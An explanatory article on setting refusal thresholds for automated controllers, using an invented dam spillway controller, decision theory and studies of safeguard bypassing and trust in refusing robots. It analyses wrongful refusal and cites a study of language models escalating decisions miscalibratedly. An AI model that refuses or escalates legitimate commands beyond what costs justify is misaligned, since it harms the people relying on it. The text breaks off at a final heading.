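# Setting refusal thresholds when wrongful refusal and wrongful compliance have different costs

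## The refusal decision and its two errors

A narrow controller is an automated system that runs one machine or process and can execute or refuse commands for it. Examples include gate controllers at dams and automatic braking units in aircraft. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for finding hazards in engineered systems, describes an aircraft's brake controller as having "very narrow responsibilities". The controller triggers the brakes when it detects a landing, while the flight crew decides when to land. Most commands a narrow controller receives are routine. Occasionally, it receives a command that would prevent a disaster if correct but cause one if mistaken, and it must execute or refuse that command without confirmation either way.

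The running example is an invented dam, an earth embankment with a gated spillway that carries surplus water past it. A controller moves the gates to keep the reservoir at a scheduled level. On a night of heavy rain, the controller receives a remote command, with valid credentials, to open the spillway fully. The level gauge reads high, but still below the crest. An operator may have seen a flood coming down the valley that the gauge will not register for another hour. Refusing could then destroy the dam, because water running over an earth embankment erodes it, and a breach releases the whole reservoir. But the operator may have meant the command for another dam, or someone may have stolen the credentials and forged it. Complying would then send the spillway's full discharge into a valley where nobody has been warned.

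The story is invented, but its elements are common. *Operational Related Risks* (2019), a set of training slides from the US Bureau of Reclamation, lists operator error, inadvertent operation, misoperation of gates and remote operation among the ways that operating a dam can endanger it, and describes such events as frequent.

A command is harmful if executing it, in the actual circumstances, does more harm than refusing it. It is legitimate if executing it is the better course. With two kinds of command and two responses there are four outcomes:

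| | Controller executes | Controller refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate command** | Correct: the reservoir falls and the dam stands | Wrongful refusal: the reservoir may overtop the dam |
| **Harmful command** | Wrongful compliance: a needless flood downstream | Correct: the gates stay on schedule |

Each error has its own rate:

wrongful-refusal rate = legitimate commands refused ÷ all legitimate commands

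wrongful-compliance rate = harmful commands executed ÷ all harmful commands

A controller can bring its wrongful compliance rate to zero by refusing everything, or its wrongful refusal rate to zero by executing everything, so a figure for one rate means little without the other.

### Why refusal is not a neutral default

A controller can allow damage by doing nothing, so refusal is not always a safe fallback. At the dam, the water keeps rising while the controller refuses to act. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe: failing to provide it, providing it, providing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. In their example, an aircraft's automatic braking unit creates a hazard if it withholds the brake command while the aircraft rolls out after landing, or if it gives the command during a normal takeoff.

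In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in a crosswind, one side first, on a wet runway (Thomas, 2018). The software's tests for being on the ground included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. Because one side was still light and the wheels were sliding on water, the wheel brakes stayed off for four seconds and the reverse thrusters for nine, by which time the aircraft had used 1,525 of the runway's 2,800 metres. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the weight condition to 2 tons. The rule did not estimate probability, and one accident cannot show where the condition should have been set, but the case has the structure of a wrongful refusal because the software required more evidence than a real landing supplied.

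The definition of "harmful" leaves out the sender's intent for a related reason. What the water does depends on the reservoir and the valley, whoever sent the command. An honest operator who types the wrong dam's identifier has sent a harmful command. A forged command counts as legitimate in this sense if it happens to arrive just as the reservoir is about to overtop. Intent still matters as evidence, since forgers seldom want to protect the dam. The definition is also comparative. Opening a spillway during a great flood can be right even if it floods houses downstream, because a breach would be worse.

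### What kind of refusal this is

Machines fail to carry out commands for many reasons, most of which do not involve a threshold. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. A household robot with an empty battery is unable to fetch a sandwich, even if it rates the request as almost certainly harmless. A jammed gate motor is a malfunction and involves no decision. A machine can also have a fixed prohibition, which makes it refuse certain commands whatever the evidence. Slavkovik and colleagues consider this simple to build but not very robust. If the designers of the dam's controller had prohibited it from ever opening the spillway fully, they would have decided in advance that it should refuse that command, whether the emergency was real or the command was forged.

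Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, whose work on robots that reject directives is summarised by Slavkovik and colleagues, proposed five tests for a command, applied in sequence: whether the robot knows how to do it, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now given its other goals, whether its role obliges it to, and whether doing it would break a norm. This section concerns commands that these tests don't settle. The gate controller knows how to open the spillway, can do so at once, and takes orders from people entitled to give them, but it may still be unable to tell whether opening the gates would save people or drown them. The closest example in Slavkovik and colleagues is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when the pedestrian light is green but a driver is running the red light.

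They argue that the person giving the order should be able to override a safety refusal when only that person is at risk, but not when bystanders are, since bystanders have not consented. In the dam case, this restriction can harm the bystanders it is meant to protect. Both a needless release and a breach endanger people downstream, so they are worse off if the refusal is mistaken and the operator cannot override it.

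A gate controller only needs to decide whether to carry out a particular directive. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) calls this immediate decision command rejection and separates it from a wider "intelligent disobedience", which also covers the plan behind the directive and the machine's continuing mission.

### Scores, thresholds and the trade between errors

A controller that cannot know whether a command is harmful can still combine its evidence (the gauge, the weather, and the route by which the command came) into a score. The most useful score is p, the controller's estimate of the probability that the command is harmful, given all that evidence. The controller refuses when p is above the refusal threshold, t.

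Mistakes remain because the same evidence can accompany either kind of command. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with the eye disease glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A high reservoir and valid credentials can likewise accompany either kind of command.

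Suppose the dam's engineers have collected 100 past and simulated commands, worked out afterwards which were harmful, and grouped them by the score the controller gave each one. All the numbers are invented.

| Score p | Legitimate | Harmful | Threshold t that refuses this row and those above it | Wrongful-refusal rate | Wrongful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 | 2/80 = 2.5% | 12/20 = 60% |
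| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 7/80 = 8.75% | 7/20 = 35% |
| 0.20 | 16 | 4 | 0.1 | 23/80 = 28.75% | 3/20 = 15% |
| 0.05 | 57 | 3 | 0 | 80/80 = 100% | 0/20 = 0% |

The base rate is the share of all incoming commands that are harmful. Here it is 20 in 100, which is surely far too high for a real dam but keeps the counts easy to read. The base rate also affects what share of refusals are wrong. At t = 0.3 the controller refuses 20 commands, of which seven are legitimate, so 35% of its refusals are wrong. Its wrongful-refusal rate is under 9%, because that rate is the share of the 80 legitimate commands that it refuses.

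The last two columns show that each lower threshold catches more harmful commands but also blocks more legitimate ones. Swets and colleagues illustrate the same tradeoff with breast X-rays. If a radiologist calls for further examination at a 0.02 probability of cancer instead of 0.05, this might find 15 more of every 100 cancers present but also alarm 30 more of every 100 women without cancer. The better setting depends on the costs of the two errors, and a short formula gives the threshold t from those costs.

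Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Suppose the engineers install a gauge upstream that lets the controller sort the same 100 commands into two groups. One group has 20 commands with a score of 0.90, 18 of them harmful, and the other has 80 commands with a score of 0.025, two of them harmful. With any threshold between those scores, the controller wrongly refuses 2.5% of legitimate commands and wrongly executes 10% of harmful ones. With the old evidence, it wrongly executed 60% of harmful commands at the same wrongful-refusal rate.

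This trade-off is usually drawn as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces the first use of such curves to the Second World War, when analysts assessed how well radar equipment told enemy planes from random interference. For a controller, the horizontal axis is the wrongful-refusal rate, and the vertical axis is the share of harmful commands refused (100% minus the wrongful-compliance rate). Each threshold gives one point, and the first three rows of the table give (2.5%, 40%), (8.75%, 65%) and (28.75%, 85%). The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the controller executes everything, to the upper right, where it refuses everything. Changing the threshold moves the controller along the curve, while better evidence raises the curve. With the upstream gauge, the controller refuses 90% of harmful commands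 at a 2.5% wrongful-refusal rate, compared with 40% on the old evidence.

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful command scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. With straight lines between the points, the area is about 0.85 on the old evidence and 0.94 on the new. Swets and colleagues identify the slope of the curve with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed evidence is if the command is harmful than if it is legitimate. Eight of the 20 harmful commands and two of the 80 legitimate ones scored 0.80, so the likelihood ratio at that score is 0.40 ÷ 0.025 = 16. For the next three rows the ratio is 4, 1 and about 0.2. A score of 0.20, which equals the base rate, has a ratio of 1 and so reflects no evidence either way.

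The ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the commands, not on whether the scores are calibrated. Calibrated scores match the frequency of harm, so one in five commands scored 0.20 is harmful. The scores in the table are calibrated by construction. If a software fault halved every score, the ranking and the ROC curve would not change, but the same threshold of 0.3 would stop only the top group, because the second group's scores would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. Wrongful compliance would rise from 35% to 60%.

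### Where the framing comes from

The idea of judging a decision rule by two separate error rates owes much to Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They did not expect to know whether each particular hypothesis is true, so they looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. Their sample rule rejects a hypothesis when a measured quantity exceeds a fixed value. If the hypothesis is "this command is legitimate", rejecting it when it is true is a wrongful refusal, and accepting it when it is false is a wrongful compliance. They compared the choice between the errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict. They wrote that whether convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty depends on the consequences, and that the investigator can use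 mathematics to control and minimise the risks but must decide how to balance them.

Statistical decision theory addressed that balance by assigning a loss to each wrong decision. Birnbaum (1977) regards the 1933 paper as already posing such a problem, and gives the standard industrial example, which appears in Abraham Wald's 1950 book, of a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample and must decide whether to put the whole batch on the market. Signal detection theory, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out for electronic signals in 1954, separated the quality of the evidence from the choice of threshold. Psychologists later adopted it, followed by medical researchers.

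The "reject option" comes from pattern recognition. It lets a classifier withhold its answer on an input too ambiguous to label and typically pass the input to a person. The word "reject" can mislead because here it means declining to decide, and refusing a command is itself a decision. Neyman and Pearson had already allowed that an investigator might "remain in doubt". A gate controller can similarly ask someone before acting, but this helps only if an answer can arrive before the water reaches the crest.

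## Deriving the threshold from the two costs

The threshold comes from comparing the average cost of refusing a command with the average cost of executing it. The cost of wrongful refusal, C_R, is the extra loss from refusing a legitimate command rather than executing it. The cost of wrongful compliance, C_E, is the extra loss from executing a harmful command rather than refusing it. A correct action therefore has zero cost.

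Refusing is a mistake only if the command is legitimate, which has probability 1 − p. Executing is a mistake only if the command is harmful, which has probability p. So:

average cost of refusing = (1 − p) · C_R

average cost of executing = p · C_E

Refusing is the cheaper action when

(1 − p) · C_R < p · C_E

Adding p · C_R to both sides gives

C_R < p · (C_R + C_E)

and dividing by the bracket gives

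p > C_R / (C_R + C_E)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold:

**t = C_R / (C_R + C_E)**

When p equals t the two actions cost the same, and the controller may do either. Here it executes.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Dividing the numerator and denominator by C_R gives t = 1 / (1 + C_E/C_R), so a designer can count in dollars or in thousands of dollars and get the same threshold. If wrongful compliance costs four times as much as wrongful refusal, t is 0.2. If it costs 99 times as much, t is 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors cost the same. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that ordinary classifiers use 0.5 by default because their designers built them to minimize the number of mistakes, regardless of what each one costs. A gate controller that refuses only commands that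 are "more likely harmful than not" also assumes that both errors cost the same.

In terms of odds, the rule is to refuse when p / (1 − p) exceeds C_R / C_E. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves this version for software that judges whether evidence supports or refutes a scientific claim, where wrongly declaring support is the costlier error.

### The spillway as the water rises

Suppose that on the night of heavy rain, the reservoir is high but below the crest. Refusing a real emergency command would have a cost C_R of 40, and a needless release would have a cost C_E of 160, in any unit of loss, so t = 40/200 = 0.2. Later the water rises close to the crest. C_E is still 160, but C_R is now 480, so t = 480/640 = 0.75.

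| p | Below the crest: refuse / execute | Cheaper action | Near the crest: refuse / execute | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38 / 8 | Execute | 456 / 8 | Execute |
| 0.20 | 32 / 32 | Either | 384 / 32 | Execute |
| 0.50 | 20 / 80 | Refuse | 240 / 80 | Execute |
| 0.80 | 8 / 128 | Refuse | 96 / 128 | Refuse |

At p = 0.5 the controller should refuse early in the night and execute later, even though its estimate of harm is the same. The table holds p fixed to isolate the effect of the costs. In practice high water would probably also lower p, which further favours executing, because a full opening is more likely to be right when the dam is about to overtop.

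C_R can jump like this because it is an average. Suppose a breach costs 4,800. If refusing a legitimate command leads to a breach one time in 120 while the water is below the crest, C_R is 40. If refusing leads to a breach one time in ten when the water is near the crest, C_R is 480. *PRISM* (2026) treats the cost of staying silent in the same way for software assistants that decide whether to offer help unasked, multiplying the cost of a missed need by the probability that the user needs help.

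The result can be checked against the 100 commands that the dam's engineers collected. With the early costs, refusing the two highest-scoring groups (0.80 and 0.50) produces seven wrongful refusals and seven wrongful compliances, which cost 7 × 40 + 7 × 160 = 1,400. Refusing the 0.20 group as well also costs 1,400, because those commands are exactly at the threshold. Refusing only the top group costs 2,000, and executing everything costs 3,200. With the late costs, refusing only the top group gives the lowest total, 2,880, while keeping the early policy would cost 4,480.

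### The threshold as a likelihood ratio

Engineers often find it easier to say how strongly a piece of evidence points to harm than to state p outright. The likelihood ratio expresses that strength, and Bayes' rule connects it to p. With b for the base rate:

p / (1 − p) = likelihood ratio × b / (1 − b)

Putting this into the odds form and moving the base rate to the other side gives a second version of the rule. The controller refuses when

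**likelihood ratio > (C_R / C_E) · (1 − b) / b**

If 1% of commands are harmful, the last factor is 99. With the early costs, refusal requires evidence that is more than 0.25 × 99 ≈ 25 times as probable under a harmful command as under a legitimate one. Near the crest, the evidence must be more than 3 × 99 = 297 times as probable.

These numbers are high compared with those for the engineers' 100 commands, of which 20% were harmful. There, the likelihood ratio had to reach only 1 with the early costs and 12 with the late ones, and the most suspicious group, at 16, passed both. At a base rate of 1%, the same evidence is too weak for either, because it brings p to only about 0.14. The lower base rate reduces the probability that the evidence supports but leaves the threshold on p unchanged, so a controller that learned its scores on the engineers' collection must convert them before using them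 on a real dam. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a general formula for the conversion. It assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that harmful and legitimate commands each still look the way they did in the collection. This assumption fails if a forger adopts new methods.

The formula also shows that changing the base rate can have the same effect as changing the costs, as Ling and Sheng note. Doubling the prior odds of harm lowers the evidence threshold for refusal exactly as much as doubling C_E or halving C_R.

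An earlier form of the rule comes from work on machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading a badly printed character as a statistical decision. The designer assigns a weight to each consequence in advance, and the machine minimises the expected total. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, credits Chow with introducing this framework, Bayesian decision theory, into pattern recognition. Chow's machine could also withhold an answer, which he assumed to be worse than a correct answer and better than a wrong one. Without that option, Hu's general formula reduces to the likelihood-ratio rule above.

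*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule depends only on whether a probability exceeds the threshold. If withholding an answer costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine answers only when one label has a probability above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Likewise, a gate controller with a threshold of 0.2 only has to determine whether a command falls above or below 0.2.

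### Elkan's cost table and its conditions

C_R and C_E compress four losses into two numbers. Correct actions usually have losses of their own: an orderly release in a real flood still damages some fields, and refusing a forged command still leaves the owner with an investigation to pay for. Elkan's analysis starts from the full table. Invented figures for the early part of the night might be:

| | Controller executes | Controller refuses |
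|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate command** | 20 | 60 |
| **Harmful command** | 165 | 5 |

C_R is the difference along the top row, 60 − 20 = 40, and C_E is the difference along the bottom row, 165 − 5 = 160. The threshold is again 0.2. A designer who used 60 and 165 without subtracting would get 60/225, or about 0.27. The controller would then execute a command with p = 0.25, for an average loss of 56.25, although refusing it would have an average loss of only 46.25.

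Elkan requires the wrong action to cost more than the right one for each kind of command, and calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. In the present terms, C_R and C_E must both be positive. The definitions of "legitimate" and "harmful" guarantee this, but a designer who fills in the table from estimates can still violate it:

- If C_R is zero or negative while C_E is positive, refusing is never worse than executing, and the best policy is to refuse every time. The designer has written a fixed prohibition and needs no estimate of p.
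- If C_E is zero or negative while C_R is positive, the best policy is to execute every time.
- Elkan leaves the case where both conditions fail to the reader. If both differences are negative, the inequality turns round and the controller refuses the commands least likely to be harmful. Most likely the designer has swapped the labels.

Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different starting points. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan objects that turning away any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so the two refusal entries must be equal. One customer for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome should leave the bank 4 units worse off, and four borrowers who repay should leave it 4 better off. That is a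 gap of 8, but the published table makes it 6.

The threshold is 1/6 with either version of the table because, as Ling and Sheng show, adding the same amount to both losses for one kind of case changes no decision. The slip does distort total losses, so it could mislead an owner who compares the losses at two dams when one receives more forged commands than the other.

### A threshold for each command and each state

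Since t depends on the costs, a controller needs a new threshold wherever the costs change. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Refusing a legitimate transaction is therefore worse than approving it by C_R = 20 + 0.02x, and approving a fraudulent one is worse than refusing it by C_E = 20 + x. The bank should refuse a $20 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.34, a $100 purchase above about 0.15, and a $1,000 purchase above about 0.04, so it should refuse many large transactions that are probably legitimate.

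At the dam, both the command and the water level change the costs. With further invented figures:

| Command | Reservoir | C_R | C_E | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open spillway fully | High, below crest | 40 | 160 | 0.20 |
| Open spillway by a tenth | High, below crest | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Open spillway fully | Near crest | 480 | 160 | 0.75 |
| Close all gates | Near crest | 5 | 495 | 0.01 |

A single threshold of 0.2 for all four would be too low for some and too high for others. Near the crest, the controller would refuse a full opening at p = 0.5, at an average cost of 240 instead of 80 for obeying. It would also obey an order to close the gates at p = 0.1, at an average cost of 49.5 instead of 4.5 for refusing.

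Fixed thresholds are still common. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse instructions, includes a policy that refuses whenever estimated risk passes one set value, and describes this as the pattern of classic risk filters in robotics. By contrast, TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision, varies its thresholds with altitude, because earlier warnings give more protection but also more needless alerts. These thresholds are warning times rather than probabilities. Below about 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend.

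### Language models and the cost ratio

A designer could describe the situation to a language model and let it choose its own threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested a closely related decision. Eight models made predictions about hotel bookings, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it to a person. Escalating always costs some labour, but acting on a wrong prediction costs more. The threshold formula applies here, with the labour cost as C_R and the cost of an error minus the labour cost as C_E. When an error costs four times as much as escalating, the model should escalate if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/4.

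The researchers told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and found the stated accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. For GPT-5-mini this was 53%, which would be right if errors cost about twice as much as escalating. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, it was 91%, which implies a ratio of about 11. Two models had fitted values above 100%, which no cost ratio can justify.

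Stating the 4:1 ratio in the prompt raised the share of decisions that matched the optimal rule from 62.0% to 63.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 64.7% to 75.8% for GPT-5-mini. Adding more reasoning raised the shares to 78.8% and 87.1%, respectively. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written-out cost calculations, it made one error, in a case where the two costs were equal.

Stronger models have since appeared, so these percentages may not describe current systems. But the comparison is one line of arithmetic, and a designer who uses a language model to estimate p can do the comparison in ordinary code.

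### Premises of the expected-cost rule

The argument for the formula assumes that the two errors have costs on a common scale and that the controller's p is calibrated. It also assumes that the designer either faces many such decisions, so that losses average out, or is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. If all these assumptions hold, the action with the lower average cost is better, but each can fail.

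**Comparable costs.** Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary, and may be lost time or the severity of an illness. But the costs of a needless flood and a breached dam must be measured on the same scale, even though they may fall on different people. Any threshold implies a ratio between the two costs, whether or not anyone chose it. Rearranging the formula gives C_E/C_R = (1 − t)/t, so a controller with t = 0.2 treats a wrongful compliance as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. In the breast X-ray example of Swets and colleagues, moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02 amounts to treating a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 19. Someone can reasonably object that drowned livestock and drowned people cannot be measured on one scale. Declining to compare them leaves the ratio in place but unstated, though the objection does show that the figures need a defence,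 and estimating them is a separate task.

**Calibrated probabilities.** If a controller's estimates run 0.1 too low, a threshold of 0.2 works as a threshold of 0.3. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. A designer with enough past cases can partly avoid the need for calibrated probabilities. Ling and Sheng describe a method that tries each possible threshold on known cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, which requires only that the scores rank the cases correctly. Elkan recommends a similar step for naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier that usually ranks cases well but tends to give probabilities that are too extreme. This is hard to do for a dam, because few owners have records of many forged emergency commands.

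**The formula assumes many decisions or a risk-neutral designer.** A bank approves so many transactions that its actual loss per transaction is close to the average. A dam may receive an emergency command to open fully only a few times in its life. Near the crest, with p = 0.8, refusing is the better choice under the formula because its average cost is 96, against 128 for executing. But that 96 comes from a 2% chance of a breach costing 4,800 and a 98% chance of no loss. If that situation arose five times at each of many dams, about nine in ten would never suffer a breach from it and the rest would suffer at least one, so no dam's actual loss would match the average.

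The Bureau of Reclamation has faced this problem with the 360 dams and dikes in the western United States covered by its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022). The Bureau estimates each facility's expected deaths per year by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the deaths it would cause and adding the results. It also tracks the yearly probability of failure, which can distinguish facilities with the same expected deaths. For example, a one-in-100 yearly chance of killing one person and a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 100 both come to 0.01 deaths a year. The Bureau does not use an average death toll per failure in its assessments because, it says, a dam "cannot fail in an 'average' manner".

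A designer who fears a breach more than its average damage suggests can keep the formula and change the costs. If the designer counts a breach as twice as bad as its damage, C_R near the crest becomes 960 and t rises to 960/1,120, or about 0.86. At p = 0.8 the controller now executes the order, accepting probable flood damage of 160 to avoid a small chance of losing the dam. Greater caution means refusing less here, because wrongful refusal could cause the breach. The same caution would lower the threshold for the order to close all the gates.

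This answers the objection only in part. Doubling the weight on a breach is a judgement about risk, and the designer has to state and defend it separately from the estimate of damage. The adjusted formula also allows any risk of a breach if the harm on the other side is large enough. Someone who thinks some losses should never be traded off this way will prefer to cap the rate of one error, and then C_R and C_E alone no longer set the threshold.

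## Estimating what each error costs

C_R and C_E are each the difference in cost between two outcomes, so they depend on what happens after the controller acts. Near the crest, C_R was 480 because refusing a legitimate command would lead to a breach costing 4,800 one time in ten. If the owner stations a gatekeeper at the dam who can open the spillway by hand and prevents three-quarters of those breaches, refusal leads to a breach one time in 40, C_R falls to 120, and t falls from 0.75 to 120/280, or about 0.43.

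Reversibility lowers the other cost, C_E. Suppose instead that staff watching a downstream gauge can spot a needless release and close the gates early enough to avoid three-quarters of the damage. C_E falls from 160 to 40, and t rises to 480/520, or about 0.92. With both measures in place, t returns to its original value, 120/160 = 0.75. But at p = 0.5 the better action now costs 20 on average, compared with 80 before, so the threshold alone does not show how much a backup reduces the expected cost.

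The designer has to judge the backup by how it performs when legitimate emergency commands arrive. Those commands come mostly during major floods, when the road to the dam may be under water, so a gatekeeper who arrives in time for nearly every drill might miss half of the real emergencies. A second operator in the control room adds little if both operators rely on the same faulty gauge. A filling reservoir also has no safe stop, unlike machines such as a factory press, which can stand still while losing only some production.

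### Delay, permanence and who pays

A refusal often only delays the action, and the harm from delay rarely grows at a steady rate. An hour's wait may do no harm early in the night but destroy the dam near the crest. The designer should therefore estimate the loss up to the time when someone could correct the refusal. Refusing also keeps the choice open, because the controller can still release the water later, whereas nobody can recall it once released. That advantage disappears once waiting could cause a breach. A designer who has already counted the full loss from permanent damage should not add a penalty for its permanence.

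The losses may fall on different people. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish danger to the user, to the surroundings and to the machine. They give the example of a passenger who tells a robot taxi to drive off-road, which is safe for the passenger but will damage the car, and ask whose machine it is to damage. Ownership seems to matter to the public too. In Robohub's poll *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink*, which had 325 responses, people's views on whether a care robot should obey an unhealthy request depended significantly on who owned the robot.

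Liability determines who pays for the damage, and a designer who counts only the owner's liability can get the threshold badly wrong. Suppose a court would charge the dam's owner the whole cost of a needless release but only a twelfth of the cost of a breach, blaming the rest on the storm. Near the crest, the owner's C_R is then 40, which gives t = 0.2, whereas counting everyone's losses gives t = 0.75. With the owner's threshold, the controller would refuse at p = 0.5, which protects the owner's finances but increases the valley's expected losses. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users force through some refused commands if they accept liability, but accepting liability does not reduce the damage either.

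### People disable devices that block them

Wrongful refusals also affect what people do later, and one well-documented response is to disable the device. An interlocked guard, for example, stops a machine whenever someone opens the guard, so it blocks a legitimate command every time a technician must watch a moving part to find a fault.

The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace-safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks. Troubleshooting and fault clearance were named by 63.3% as tasks that most often led to this, and setup and repair by about half. About 45% said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, while 15% said the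 same of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

A quarter of respondents knew of an accident that a defeated safeguard had caused at their own company or one they supervised. The share was 36.8% where managers tolerated the practice and 17.9% where they did not. Respondents chose to answer a short questionnaire that DGUV distributed through trade fairs, journals and social media, so these estimates are better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its size. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards, although none of the survey's 16 questions asked how many injuries occurred.

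*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier German study based on a questionnaire sent to about 1,000 experts and an examination of about 200 machines. Accounts of its main result differ. A DGUV summary says at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had been tampered with, while KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) applies the 37% to protective devices. The later figure of 27.2% is therefore weak evidence of a decline, although 57% of the later respondents believed there had been one.

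Alarms have caused similar behaviour. *Can nuisance alarms break the operator*, an article by the safety consultancy exida, reports that the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had disabled the automatic evacuation horn so that false alarms would not wake people at three in the morning. When the gas detectors went off in 2010, ten minutes passed before the evacuation signal. Pilots have also switched off ground-collision warnings.

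In a laboratory experiment, 138 students worked on tasks while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students ignored some alarms, and they tended to match their response rate to the share that were true. But air traffic data on 495 conflict alerts, 45% of them false, gave no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers often acted before the alert because they could see the aircraft converging. This suggests a refusal does less lasting damage when operators can check the reasons for it.

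Suppose that early in the night, with C_R at 40 and C_E at 160, one wrongful refusal in 16 leads the dam's staff to disable the controller. Before anyone restores it, two harmful commands that it would have stopped are executed, at a cost of 320. Each wrongful refusal then costs an extra 320/16 = 20 on average. C_R rises to 60 and t to 60/220, or about 0.27, so the controller should execute a command with p = 0.25 that it would otherwise have refused. The extra cost probably varies from one refusal to the next, because staff may tolerate the first wrongful refusal and disable the controller after the fifth.

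Designers can also remove the reason for bypassing safeguards. KANBrief attributes much of the bypassing to machines that have no safe way to do setup or troubleshooting. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special operating modes and hold-to-run controls, which move the machine only while the operator holds them. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, reports that the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to analyse why users regularly bypass a safeguard and, if necessary, to act on it.

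### How people judge robots that refuse

Most experiments on refusing robots test correct refusals. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked 55 volunteers from two US naval centres to compare two fictional warehouse robots. One obeyed an order to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit, and the other refused and explained why. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants rated the refusing robot's trustworthiness at 3.75 and the obedient robot's at 2.84, although they found the refusing robot slightly less predictable. Briggs and Wasylyshyn did not test mistaken refusals, and they warn that these might leave a robot less trusted than one that always obeys.

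The robot benchmark *When Robots Say No* has the same gap. Its trust ratings come from 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, who judged responses to ten clearly risky requests. Average trust was 2.84 out of 7 when the robot complied and above 6 when it refused. The benchmark uses these ratings to simulate a user's trust, and its formula raises trust after every explained refusal, even an unnecessary one. An estimate of C_R from this simulation would leave out the trust lost through wrongful refusals.

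Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *When Robots Say No*, came closer to measuring that loss. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner that declined to help for 30 seconds halfway through because it was helping someone out of the building, which the players could not see. Half the players were told only that the robot was busy, and their average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 out of 10. The other half were told the real reason, and their trust fell almost as far, from 7.95 to 4.74. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it. However, scores on a longer questionnaire given at the start and end fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the evidence that explaining helps comes from the ratings during play.

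The reason given for a refusal may also matter. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied commands that were both wrong and physically difficult for a robot. They concluded from people's preferences that the robot should consistently give the moral reason.

A designer who measures only task performance may overlook some of the harm these errors cause. In *Rebellion and Obedience* (2019), users of a handheld robot reported more frustration when it worked against their predicted intentions, and the effect on frustration was larger than the effect on performance. Approval ratings can help predict whether people will keep using a machine, but they do not measure the harm its refusals cause. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki, Kunnari and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 2,150 people in total,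 about a doctor ordering a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants preferred nurses, human or robot, who respected the patient's wishes, whether the patient lived or died.

### Eliciting the ratio

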